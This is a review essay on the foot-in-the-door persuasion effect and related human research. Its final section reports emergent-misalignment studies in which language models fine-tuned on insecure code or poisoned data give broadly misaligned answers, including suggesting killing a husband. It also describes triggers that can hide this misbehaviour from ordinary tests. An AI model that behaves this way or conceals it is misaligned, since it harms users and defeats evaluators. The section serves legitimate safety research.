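Dolinski doubts that people would make this comparison after several days, with a different person asking. He also points out that just hearing the easy request should be enough to provide the comparison, yet people who refuse the first request nearly always refuse the next one. This second objection is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because people who refuse to answer a few questions are probably less obliging anyway. A more serious problem is that Cantrill and Seibold's own research didn't confirm their model.

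Sometimes the word "yes" may be all that comes to mind. In an experiment by Nicolas Guéguen and colleagues (2013), a young woman asked men in the street to take home a 45-question survey about their eating habits. Some of them first answered eight questions about odd jobs around the house. Half of these men were asked questions that nearly all were bound to get a yes, such as whether they had ever put together a storage unit, and the other half were asked questions that nearly all were bound to get a no, such as whether they had ever installed a solar water heater.

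| What happened before the request | Agreed to take the survey |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| Eight questions, answered "no" | 60% |
| Eight questions, answered "yes" | 83% |

The men in the bottom two rows had done the same favour, so they had equal reason to think of themselves as helpful. If saying yes rather than no really added 23 points, something besides self-image contributed. Dolinski suggests that repeating a response makes people more likely to give it again, and notes that this should affect only requests that follow immediately. The men who said yes may also have been in a better mood after thinking about things they had managed to do. Another reason for caution is that other researchers have questioned the plausibility of many of Guéguen's results, and journals have retracted some of his papers.

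Availability predicts fairly narrow carryover, to requests that bring the same thoughts to mind, usually because they involve the same cause or a similar task. The carryover doesn't depend on who is asking, except that a familiar voice can also remind people of the earlier request. A habit of answering yes could affect any request, but it would hardly outlast the conversation.

### Trust after a harmless conversation

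Trust must have mattered in Palo Alto. A woman who lets five or six unknown men into her house wants to know that they are who they say they are, and the caller had asked her about soap three days earlier without doing anything alarming. The familiarization condition doesn't rule out this explanation, because it controlled for name recognition better than for trust.

Nobody seems to have developed trust into a full explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect, and it is not among the six processes in Burger's review. The account has to draw on research with other aims, so no experiments have been designed to test it. This makes it hard to refute, and some of what follows depends on guesses about what a supporter would say.

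A harmless first conversation is rather weak evidence that someone is honest. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that a caller is genuine, and that 98% of genuine callers and 70% of dishonest ones would ask a few innocent questions about soap and hang up. Her estimate should then rise only to about 85%, because most dishonest callers would behave the same way. That could still persuade someone who was nearly willing to agree. The effect could be larger if people are easily reassured, as confidence tricksters presumably find they are.

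Trust should matter most when a request makes people feel exposed. Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig (1991) studied telephone surveys with questions that many people refuse to answer, such as how much they earn or whether they watch pornography. According to Dolinski, they found that asking personal but less intrusive questions first raised the readiness to answer by at least ten percentage points. Self-perception explains this less well, because people would have to see themselves as something like "open about private matters". It seems more likely that they were readier to answer because they had found the interviewer businesslike and discreet.

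### Whether helping seems safe

Rittle's study comes closest to a test of trust, although he was interested in how people see helping situations rather than individual requesters. Strangers may not want help, or may become unpleasant, but they usually smile and say thank you, and Rittle thought this makes helping seem safer.

In one experiment, some of the people invited to a psychology laboratory came across a child in the waiting room who was struggling with a vending machine. Most helped without being prompted, and the rest helped when the child asked. On a questionnaire afterwards, those who had helped rated their own altruism about as highly as those who hadn't met the child, but they were noticeably less inclined to think that helping a stranger could get someone into trouble.

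Dolinski reports two objections to Rittle's experiment. The first is that most people helped without a request, so this was not really a foot-in-the-door situation. The second is that people may have drawn some other conclusion about themselves that Rittle didn't measure, such as that they are submissive or support good causes. The second objection is weaker, because defenders of self-perception theory could raise it against almost any questionnaire result. Submissiveness is also an odd conclusion to draw from helping a child before the child has asked.

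Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1987) tried to separate the explanations by studying children. They reasoned that children under seven can't yet predict their future behaviour from their past behaviour, so self-perception and a wish to be consistent shouldn't affect them. In the experimental groups, the researchers gave children six coupons to exchange for toys, then asked them to give one up for poor children. A day or two later, the children could either play with attractive toys or sort coloured paper for children in hospital.

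Few five- and six-year-olds chose to sort paper, whether or not they had given up a coupon. Giving up a coupon made a difference that approached statistical significance among seven- and eight-year-olds and was clear among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Eisenberg and colleagues took this as evidence against Rittle's explanation. Dolinski answers that young children may be just as unable to revise their view of helping after one experience.

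The result is more of a problem for the explanation based on simple trust in a person, since a five-year-old can learn that an adult is nice. But the children probably trusted the adults already, and sorting paper involved no risk, so the experiment can't show much about what happens when trust is in doubt.

### The same requester or a new one

If a first request works by making the requester seem trustworthy, it should work best when the same person makes the second. Chartrand and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on this. Everyone in their four experimental groups had agreed to a small request and then heard a larger one, either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or a different one. The control group heard only the larger request.

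| Who made the larger request | At once | Two days later |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 7.0% agreed | 62.5% agreed |
| A different person | 51.4% agreed | 50.0% agreed |

In the control group, 27.0% agreed. The first favour raised compliance above that level in three of the four other groups. In the fourth, where the same person made the second request immediately, it lowered compliance by 20 percentage points.

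Judging by the percentages, each group seems to have had about 40 people. If so, the true fall could be between about 4 and 36 points, so it is probably real but may be much smaller than the observed fall. The 44-point gap between a familiar requester and a new one, when both asked without delay, is far too large to be due to chance.

If trust in the requester explained the effect, a person who had just behaved perfectly well should do better than a stranger, but in that comparison the familiar requester did far worse. After two days the familiar requester did better by 12.5 points, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be anywhere from a 9-point disadvantage to a 34-point advantage.

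Reactance and reciprocity may both have put people off the immediate second request. People dislike being manipulated, and a requester who gets a yes and at once asks for more looks as if they planned it. Most people also think favours should go both ways, and this requester is asking for a second favour before returning the first.

Both explanations fit the rest of the table. A new requester has had no favour from the person and hasn't pressured her, so she has no reason to resist. After two days, she no longer feels that the requester owes her for the small favour, and the two requests look less like a scheme. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by having the requester do something for the person between the two requests, such as giving her a cold drink. That would settle the debt, but it might make the requests look even more like a scheme.

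If the effects add up, the first favour raised compliance by about 24 points when a new person asked at once, and resistance to a familiar requester lowered it by about 44. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, also note earlier work in which too short a delay produced resistance and weakened the effect. This fits Burger's view that opposing processes can keep the average effect modest.

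But asking again at once doesn't always backfire. Peter Reingen (1978) asked students a few survey questions about an organisation that fights heart disease, then asked them for a donation to it in the same conversation. They gave more readily than students who hadn't answered questions. The continued-questions procedure also works well with the same requester and little delay, though commitment to the task may contribute. People may see several questions and a donation request as one encounter with one purpose, and resist only when a second favour seems unrelated to the first. Alternatively, the very low figure in Chartrand and colleagues' experiment may be partly due to the particular requests they used. Their experiment needs a large replication before anyone relies on the size of the reversal.

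The bottom row of the table also matters for norm activation and availability, both of which should fade over two days. Agreement with a new requester barely fell, from 51.4% to 50.0%. A sample this size can't rule out a fall of 20 points, so the result is useful mainly because it agrees with the meta-analysis.

### Experiments with a new requester and a delay

Burger also combined 28 studies in which a different person made the target request after a delay. Across these studies, 43.4% of people who had received a first request agreed to the target request, compared with 31.0% of controls. If the groups were equal in size, this 12-point gap would correspond to a correlation of about .13, in the middle of the range from the 1980s.

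He shouldn't have included Freedman and Fraser's first experiment among the 28, since the same caller made both requests to the women in Palo Alto. Removing it changes the figures very little, because the two relevant groups had only 72 women, a small part of the total. As with other combined percentages, studies with very unequal groups can distort these figures. But this comparison draws on many more studies than most, and an earlier meta-analysis by Edward Fern and colleagues (1986) also found that the technique works whether one person or two make the requests.

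Trust in a particular person therefore can't be the general explanation. People in these studies had never dealt with the person making the target request, yet the earlier favour still affected their response.

The effect of payment also counts against the trust explanation. A requester who pays a promised dollar has shown that he keeps his word, so people who were paid for the first favour should trust him at least as much as people who weren't. In the studies that Burger compared, paid people agreed to the target request less often. An offer of money for a signature may seem suspicious in the street, which could explain the lower agreement, but this is less convincing for a telephone survey, where small payments are quite normal.

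### Trusting a cause, or strangers in general

A supporter of the trust-based account can answer that trust can extend beyond the person who made the first request. If two callers represent the same charity, someone who had a pleasant conversation with one may think better of the charity, and so of the other caller. This would explain many of the results with a new requester, as long as the organisation or the cause stayed the same.

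Trust in the requester explains the other results less well. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham had a different organisation sponsor the second survey. People might still have decided that telephone surveys are harmless, but that would be trust in a type of request, not in the requester. Seligman and colleagues' finding that the issue made no difference is harder to explain, because someone who has come to trust a road-safety campaign has learned nothing about a campaign on another subject.

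That leaves trust in strangers generally, which is close to what Rittle measured. Such trust would carry over to a wide range of requests and requesters. A woman who had concluded that strangers who want help are usually pleasant would be more willing to sign petitions, give directions and lift prams, whoever was asking. An observer might easily think her character had changed, although she had only become less worried about what might happen.

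However, an adult has already dealt with many strangers. If 990 out of 1,000 were harmless, one more harmless conversation leaves her estimate of the chance that a stranger is harmless at 99.0%. For the same reason, agreeing to one small request should barely change how helpful she thinks she is. But one conversation may be all the evidence she has about a charity she had never heard of. It should therefore mainly change her trust in that organisation and hardly affect her trust in people in general.

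Another experiment is hard to explain by either trust or norm activation. Seymour Uranowitz (1975) asked women in supermarkets to guard his shopping for a few minutes. He told some that he had lost a dollar bill and others that he had lost his wallet, then came back, said he had found it and thanked them. Shortly afterwards, someone else dropped a parcel nearby. Of the women who had been told about a lost dollar, 80% told this person about the parcel, compared with 45% of those who had been told about a lost wallet and 35% of women who hadn't guarded anything.

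All the women who guarded the shopping had done the same favour for a man who turned out to be nice, so they had the same grounds for trusting strangers and the same reminder of their duty to help. The dropped parcel should also have brought similar thoughts to mind. The women differed in how good a reason they had for helping, which self-perception theory says should matter. Another possibility is that a dropped parcel seemed worth mentioning after a lost dollar but not after a lost wallet, which is a small emergency. But none of the explanations in this section predicts the difference without an addition like this.

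## How far a first compliance carries over in people

Researchers can test the explanations against each other by changing what the two requests have in common. This table shows whether each explanation predicts that the foot-in-the-door effect will persist when one shared feature changes and the other three stay the same.

| Explanation | New task | New cause | New requester | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
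| Self-perception: "I care about road safety" | Yes, if it serves road safety | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-perception: "I am helpful" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but weaker |
| Wish to look consistent | Yes | Partly | Only if the new person knows about the first act | While others remember the act |
| Commitment to a task | No | No | Partly | Until the task is finished |
| Norm activation: duty to help | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
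| Availability | Partly | No | Yes | Weaker |
| Trust in the requester | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table has no separate row for the wish to act in line with one's self-image, because this explanation predicts different things depending on how people label themselves.

Only "I am helpful" predicts some effect in every column. A good test of trait-level carryover should therefore change the task, the cause and the requester together, and leave a long gap before the target request. Freedman and Fraser did this in one group of their second experiment.

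### Freedman and Fraser's second experiment

The target request was to allow a large road-safety sign in the front yard, where it would partly block the house. Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked most of the householders for a small favour. Some were asked to display a small sign and others to sign a petition, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. The person who asked about the large sign acted as if he had nothing to do with the earlier request.

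| First request | What it shared with the target request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Small sign for safe driving | Cause and task | 19 of 25 (76.0%) |
| Small sign for keeping California beautiful | Task only | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Petition for safe driving | Cause only | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| Petition for keeping California beautiful | Neither | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |
| None | – | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |

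People who got the unrelated petition agreed about 31 percentage points more often than people who got no first request. This general part of the effect remained after all four changes. People whose first favour matched the target request in both cause and task agreed about 29 points more often than the petition group, and this further rise is the specific part. At face value, about half of the total rise was general and half depended on similarity.

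The evidence for both halves is weak. For the general half, Freedman and Fraser reported p < .08, so chance alone would produce a gap this large up to 8% of the time, and psychologists usually want less than 5%. The gap between the unrelated petition and the matching sign wasn't significant either. With about 20 people in each group, either gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points.

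The general part also depends heavily on one control group of 24 people. If the true rate of agreement without a first request were 30%, the general part would be 17 points instead of 31, yet about one in nine groups of that size would still have four or fewer people who agreed.

Freedman and Fraser also assigned people to conditions by street block. Neighbours tend to resemble each other in income and outlook, and they talk, so 19 people from a few blocks provide less information than 19 people from all over town. If each block supplied five people and the correlation between neighbours' answers was .1, those 19 people would provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. The usual statistical tests assume that people's answers are independent, so they make the results look more certain than they are.

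The three middle groups had very similar rates of agreement, but this must be partly luck, since each percentage has a margin of error of more than 20 points. Combining the groups gives 30 of 63 people agreeing (47.6%) and makes both the general and the specific part of the effect statistically significant. But combining them means deciding, after seeing the results, that sharing only the task or only the cause makes no difference.

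If the pattern is real, a narrow self-label doesn't explain well why the small safe-driving sign worked best. Someone who has concluded "I support safe driving" should be readier to accept the large sign whether she first displayed a small one or signed a petition. Yet the safe-driving petition worked no better than the one about California's beauty. Commitment to a task may be a better explanation, since a householder who has already put up a safe-driving sign could see the large one as a continuation of what she is already doing.

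Even the carryover from one cause to another is narrower than a change of character. Both requests asked householders to support a campaign for a public cause, first keeping California beautiful and then driving safely. Someone who had come to see herself as public-spirited might accept the sign without being any more willing to carry a stranger's shopping.

### Other changes of task and cause

Uranowitz's supermarket experiment, described in the previous section, tested that kind of help. Women with a weak reason for guarding the shopping were more likely to tell a stranger about a dropped parcel. This was a new task for a new person, and nobody asked for it, so a self-label such as "I say yes" can't explain the difference, though "I am helpful" can. But the opportunity to help came almost at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a self-label lasts.

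Mark Lepper (1973) found broad and longer-lasting carryover in second-grade children. An experimenter forbade them to play with an attractive toy, under either a mild or a severe threat of punishment. Some weeks later, the children played a game in which they could win a prize by lying about their scores. Those who had obeyed under the mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed under the severe one. Self-perception theory predicts this, because a child who obeys with little external justification can conclude that she is good, while a child who obeys under a severe threat learns only that she is afraid of punishment.

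This is some of the best evidence for trait-level carryover, since leaving a toy alone and reporting a score honestly have little in common. However, the children obeyed an order rather than granting a request. The severe threat could also have caused the difference by making children less honest, if it taught them that rules matter only when an adult will enforce them. And a seven-year-old has far less evidence about her own character than an adult does, so she could learn more from one act.

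Seligman and colleagues tested whether a first favour makes adults more likely to agree to a second request only if both concern the same issue. Their results suggested that the issue makes no difference. This agrees with Freedman and Fraser's petition groups, where sharing only the cause made no difference either.

Two later experiments, one by Burger and Caldwell and the other the first study by Burger and Guadagno, did not test whether compliance carries over to a different cause, because both requests were on behalf of homeless people. Dolinski's experiment with the non-existent street changed both the task and the person in need, but the second request came about 100 metres further on.

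The most important result for trait-level carryover therefore still comes largely from 19 people in 1966. A replication would need about 125 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a general effect half as large, and more if it assigned people by block.

The labels Kraut gave people affected their giving to a second charity, so a self-label can carry over to a new cause when someone else states it outright. Whether people form such a broad label on their own is still in doubt.

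### Asking for blood

A change in self-image might spread to unrelated causes but still be too weak to make people do anything difficult. In *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, Foss and Dempsey (1979) tested the effect on giving blood, which many people dread. In their first experiment, a Red Cross volunteer asked students to put a poster advertising a blood drive on their dormitory doors. The request to give blood followed immediately, or three or five days later. In the other two experiments, the first request was to answer a few questions, display a poster or recruit four friends as donors, and a different person asked for blood several days later.

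| Experiment | Agreed to give blood: first request | Agreed: no first request | Turned up: first request | Turned up: no first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in person) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| 2 (by telephone) | 21 of 80 (26%) | 6 of 30 (20%) | 3 of 105 (3%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| 3 (in person) | 38 of 95 (40%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 19 of 95 (20%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

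Foss and Dempsey's three experiments don't support their firm conclusion that the technique doesn't work with blood donation. When the experiments are combined, with more weight given to the more precise ones, a first request raised agreement by about 7 points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 5 to a rise of 18. That range includes most of the average effects from the 1980s meta-analyses. The experiments are decent evidence against a very large effect, but they couldn't have ruled out an ordinary one.

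They acknowledged that their samples were small, but replied that a small effect would not be useful to a recruiter. If 12% of people give blood when asked directly, raising that by a quarter adds only three donors per hundred people asked, and everybody has to be contacted twice. This is a good practical argument, but it has no bearing on whether the first request changes people.

One group in the third experiment did stand out. Of the students who had been asked to display a poster, 10 of 32 turned up to give blood, compared with 2 of 36 controls. Foss and Dempsey attributed the difference to previous donors, who made up 47% of the poster group and 37% of the controls. But 24% of previous donors in that experiment turned up, compared with 8% of other students, so ten extra percentage points of previous donors would explain less than 2 points of the 26-point gap. Chance is a better explanation,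 because Foss and Dempsey compared nine groups with controls on two measures each, and about one of those 18 comparisons should come out significant even if the technique has no effect.

Previous donation predicted who would turn up much better than the posters did. Among students in the first experiment who had agreed to give blood, or who came anyway, 14 of the 17 previous donors turned up, but only 4 of the 19 others did. Donors presumably already differed from the rest before they first gave blood, so the earlier donation needn't have caused the later one. Still, the contrast suggests that a poster adds little to what people already know about themselves, including how they feel about needles.

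More recent studies haven't settled the matter. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* followed the badge experiment with two more experiments, in which people wrote a slogan promoting blood donation. In the online experiment, writing a slogan had no detectable effect on people's intention to donate. In the other, on a university campus, it made students less likely to report giving blood if the researchers had first prompted them to think about making a good impression, and had no clear effect if the prompt was about helping others.

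Across all three studies, the first act had an effect of 0.31 standard deviations after a prosocial prompt and −0.26 after a prompt about impressions. Zero is within the margin of error of both figures. The negative figure is still interesting because most of the explanations in the table predict a positive effect or none.

### Spillover from one good act to another

Environmental psychologists ask similar questions about behavioural spillover, in which doing one thing makes a person more or less likely to do something related. A woman who starts taking her own bags to the supermarket might then recycle more at home (positive spillover), or she might feel that she has done enough for the planet and recycle less (negative spillover).

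Most research has found positive spillover more often than negative, according to *Identity and Guilt as Mediators of Pro-environmental Spillover* (2021). But *Behavioral spillover between the use of reusable shopping bags and recycling* (2025) cites critics who describe the effects as often weak, inconsistent and highly dependent on context. Some apparent spillover may not come from the first act, because people who care about the environment tend both to recycle and to carry their own bags. Only experiments that randomly assign the first act can separate its effect from that of existing concern for the environment.

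Even when positive spillover occurs, it usually involves a new task for the same cause. It could come from a self-label such as "I care about the environment", which would not give people a reason to help an unrelated cause, for example by donating blood.

Spillover research also suggests that easy first steps may carry over less. In a field experiment by Gneezy and colleagues (2012), prosocial acts led to more good behaviour when people saw them as costly. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* (2024) gives their explanation, that a costly act strengthens a person's identity as someone who does such things. Supporters of small first steps had hoped that voicing a green slogan online would lead people to more demanding acts, such as washing clothes at a lower temperature. *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?* (2026) traces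 this hope partly to dissonance and self-perception theory.

Bem's theory ought to predict that a more effortful first act carries over further. But the foot-in-the-door technique normally starts with a trivial request, and the 1984 meta-analysis found no advantage for more effortful ones. If costly acts increase later compliance by changing people's identity, trivial ones probably increase it in some other way.

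### When a good act makes the next one less likely

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave less morally after behaving well. Someone who gives to charity in the morning may feel entitled to pad an expense claim in the afternoon. The foot-in-the-door effect also begins with a good act, but in that case the first act makes another more likely.

The evidence for licensing has weakened as researchers have corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) compare the earlier meta-analyses. The first, by Blanken and colleagues (2015), estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations. Kuper and Bott (2019) then corrected for publication bias separately with a selection model, which accounts for non-significant results being less likely to be published, and with PET-PEESE,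 a regression that estimates the effect expected in a very precise study.

Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined licensing and foot-in-the-door experiments in a much larger analysis, with 217 effects of good first acts and 31,242 participants. The table's last column converts each estimate into percentages, assuming that half of the people who did no first good deed would later behave well.

| Estimate of moral licensing | Size in standard deviations | Share behaving well after a first good deed |
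|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues | 0.31 | 36% |
| Kuper and Bott, selection model | 0.18 | 42% |
| Kuper and Bott, PET-PEESE | −0.05 | 52% |
| Ferguson and colleagues, without foot-in-the-door studies | 0.11 | 45% |

*Licensing via Credentials* reports that the PET-PEESE figure is compatible with anything from −0.26 to 0.16, which is too imprecise to show that licensing doesn't exist. But researchers ran three large replications of a licensing experiment and found no significant effect when they combined them with the original studies. A small average effect, or none, now seems much more likely than the original estimate.

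For carryover, the results by type of study matter more than the average. Ferguson and colleagues found that a good first act reliably led to more good behaviour only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, where the effect was 0.44 standard deviations (a correlation of about .21, somewhat above the 1980s averages). A good first act reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured bad behaviour afterwards (an effect of 0.25).

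These experiments are a serious problem for trait-level carryover. If granting a favour made people think of themselves as good, and they acted accordingly, they should also cheat less and help more when nobody asks. Instead, they reliably became more helpful only when someone made another request, and they behaved slightly worse when they had an opportunity to do something wrong. Uranowitz's and Lepper's results support trait-level carryover, but each comes from a single old experiment.

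A defender of trait-level carryover could answer that licensing and foot-in-the-door studies also differ in the first act they use. Licensing researchers often choose one that people can be proud of, while foot-in-the-door researchers choose one that people barely notice. Pride might suppress a change in self-image that would otherwise have shown. But then the change would appear only when people pay little attention to what they have done, which fits poorly with the idea that they learn from it.

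### What decides the direction

Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, lists several conditions that may determine whether people stay consistent or license themselves, but calls the question "not well-understood". Licensing is more likely than consistency when people think about concrete acts rather than abstract traits, when the act was recent rather than distant, and when it was costless rather than costly. People also tend to ease off after a good deed if they see it as progress towards a goal, and to keep going if they see it as a sign of commitment to a value.

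The distinction between acts and traits fits self-perception theory, since thinking "I am helpful" gives a woman a reason to do more, whereas thinking "I signed a petition" lets her feel she has done enough. The claim about recent acts also fits Chartrand and colleagues' finding that an immediate second request from the same person backfired but a delayed one didn't. The claim about cost fits less well, because it implies that the usual first request in a foot-in-the-door study should reduce later compliance.

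Being watched may matter more than any of these. Rotella and colleagues analysed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found that licensing was stronger when other people had observed the first act. In an earlier version with 111 experiments, they estimated the effect at 0.61 standard deviations for people who were observed and 0.14 for everyone else. On the same assumption as in the table, the share behaving well would fall from 50% to 25% among people who were observed and to 44% among the rest.

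If people complied again to look consistent, an audience for the first act should make them more likely to agree to a second request, but the studies found the opposite. It seems more likely that people want a good reputation and feel less need to help once they have earned it. The blood-donation studies tentatively support this, because the first act seemed to reduce later compliance only among students who had been thinking about impressions. However, most of these comparisons are between different experiments, and the ones with observers may also have differed in other ways.

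In a foot-in-the-door experiment, the first requester always knows that the person said yes. If reputation drives licensing, the foot-in-the-door effect should be weakest when the same requester returns immediately, and stronger when the second request comes from someone new who doesn't know about the first yes. Chartrand and colleagues found this pattern, but reactance and reciprocity also predict it.

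### Whether bad acts spread further

Bem's theory gives a reason to expect a bad act to change people more than a good one. Most people behave decently most of the time, so a serious lapse reveals more about someone than decent behaviour does. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a dishonest person, and that 40% of dishonest people but only 5% of honest ones would keep a wallet they found. By Bayes' rule, keeping a wallet would raise that probability to 47%, while handing it in would lower it only to about 7%.

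But people would rather not think badly of themselves. The man can tell himself that he needed the money or that the owner was obviously rich, and such an excuse works as an external justification whether or not it is true. Or he may feel guilty and try to make up for what he did. Ferguson and colleagues note that a bad first act leads to further bad behaviour in some experiments and to better behaviour in others.

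The foot-in-the-door experiments contain little evidence that negative acts affect later behavior more than positive ones. In Snyder and Cunningham's telephone survey, refusing the first request changed later agreement no more than granting it did, and refusing a survey is not much of a moral failing. Kraut's labels both raised and lowered later giving, but a canvasser who calls someone uncharitable adds a judgment to whatever that person infers from her own behavior. A fair comparison would need good and bad acts that are equally unusual and equally easy to excuse, followed by the same opportunity to behave well or badly in an unrelated situation.

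## Emergent misalignment: how far narrow training spreads in language models

Experiments with people haven't settled whether one bad act makes unrelated bad acts more likely. Researchers can test a similar question more cleanly in language models, because they can train one copy of a model on thousands of bad outputs of a single kind and another on good ones, then compare how the two behave on other tasks.

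They do this by fine-tuning, in which a model that can already produce text gets further training on a smaller set of example prompts and responses. Each training step slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make responses like the examples more likely.

### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025 and published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code and the response contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the responses contained no warning about it (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

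After this training, the model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*. When the researchers asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. In one example from Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, a user who had had enough of her husband asked what to do, and the model suggested having him killed.

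To check whether fine-tuning on any kind of code would produce the effect, the researchers trained another copy on the same requests with secure code in the responses. The Decoder reports that this copy showed no misalignment. Since only the responses differed, the security flaws must have caused the change.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the comparison in four models. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored how well aligned each answer was, from 0 to 100.

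| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did not harm the two OpenAI models, but it lowered the scores of Alibaba's two Qwen models and made many of Qwen3's answers incoherent. About a third of the drop in Qwen3's score after training on insecure code therefore probably reflects general damage from the training.

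The size of the effect also depends on what researchers count. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer as emergent misalignment only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. Under this rule, if a model trained on risky financial advice recommends a reckless investment to someone who asks how to make money quickly, the answer doesn't count. The paper also cites an earlier finding that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, training on insecure code produced emergent misalignment only in versions specialised for coding.

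### Prompts that resemble the training data

Misaligned answers become more common when a prompt resembles the training examples. Betley and colleagues saw this when they made the model format its answers as code. In a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, one of the researchers, describes another model they trained to produce number sequences that included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It gave misaligned answers when prompts were formatted like the training data.

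Dubiński and colleagues showed how strong this dependence can be by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when an instruction told it to put its answer inside a Python template. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with the template was still 22.3%.

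The prompt can also resemble the training data in subject. Another experiment used recipes as training data, and the fish recipes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

In both experiments, a narrow trigger set off misbehaviour that went well beyond insecure code or poisoned fish, so a test that uses only ordinary questions could miss it entirely.

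Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured resemblance between prompts using activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes when it processes a prompt. Prompts with similar activations are ones the model represents similarly. Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data.

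That figure overstates how easy prediction is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. The direction of the relationship is still convincing, because it was the same in all 12 cases and the relationship was almost absent in the original models.

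They also changed the format of training examples while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code. On average, this roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. If fine-tuning simply taught a model to be bad, the format of the examples shouldn't matter so much.

### Persona features

According to Nature Asia (2026), Betley and colleagues suggested that training a model to behave badly in one task reinforces that type of behaviour, but how it spreads to other tasks remained unclear. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offer an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They looked for changes inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and researchers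 can often guess its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down as follows:

1. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and recorded how active each feature was.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model, which is called steering, to see whether it would start giving misaligned answers. They also subtracted the strongest ones from the misaligned models.
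4. They read the texts that most activated the ten features with the strongest effects.

The feature with the largest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Weakening it in the misaligned models made misaligned answers much less common.

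On their account, a model learns about many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, from its original training text. A malicious character would be more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code without a warning. Fine-tuning can therefore make the training examples more probable by strengthening that character, which also strengthens its other habits.

A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a model initially gives a weight of 1 in 1,000 to a malicious character that is ten times as likely as the usual assistant to give each insecure response. If the model updated by Bayes' rule, that weight would rise to about 50% after three examples and 99.9% after six. Real fine-tuning is clearly less drastic. The Decoder reports that models trained on 500 different examples showed little misalignment, and even after 6,000, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only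 a fifth of the time. The training seems to make the model more likely to respond as such a character, but not to make that its usual behavior.

Several other results support the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something the model already contains. Wang and colleagues got the same kind of misalignment from bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score contains far less information than a written example, so it is hard to see how it could teach a model a new character. After they rewarded o3-mini for bad answers, the reasoning it writes out before answering sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona.

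Steering alone is limited evidence, because pushing a model hard in some direction can make it misbehave in ways that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers removed a small set of persona-related directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. So in that model, broad misalignment depended on the persona-related directions.

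Misaligned models may not all have the same evil character. Wang and colleagues found that different training data activated different mixtures of features, several of them related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors. Li and colleagues found that the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

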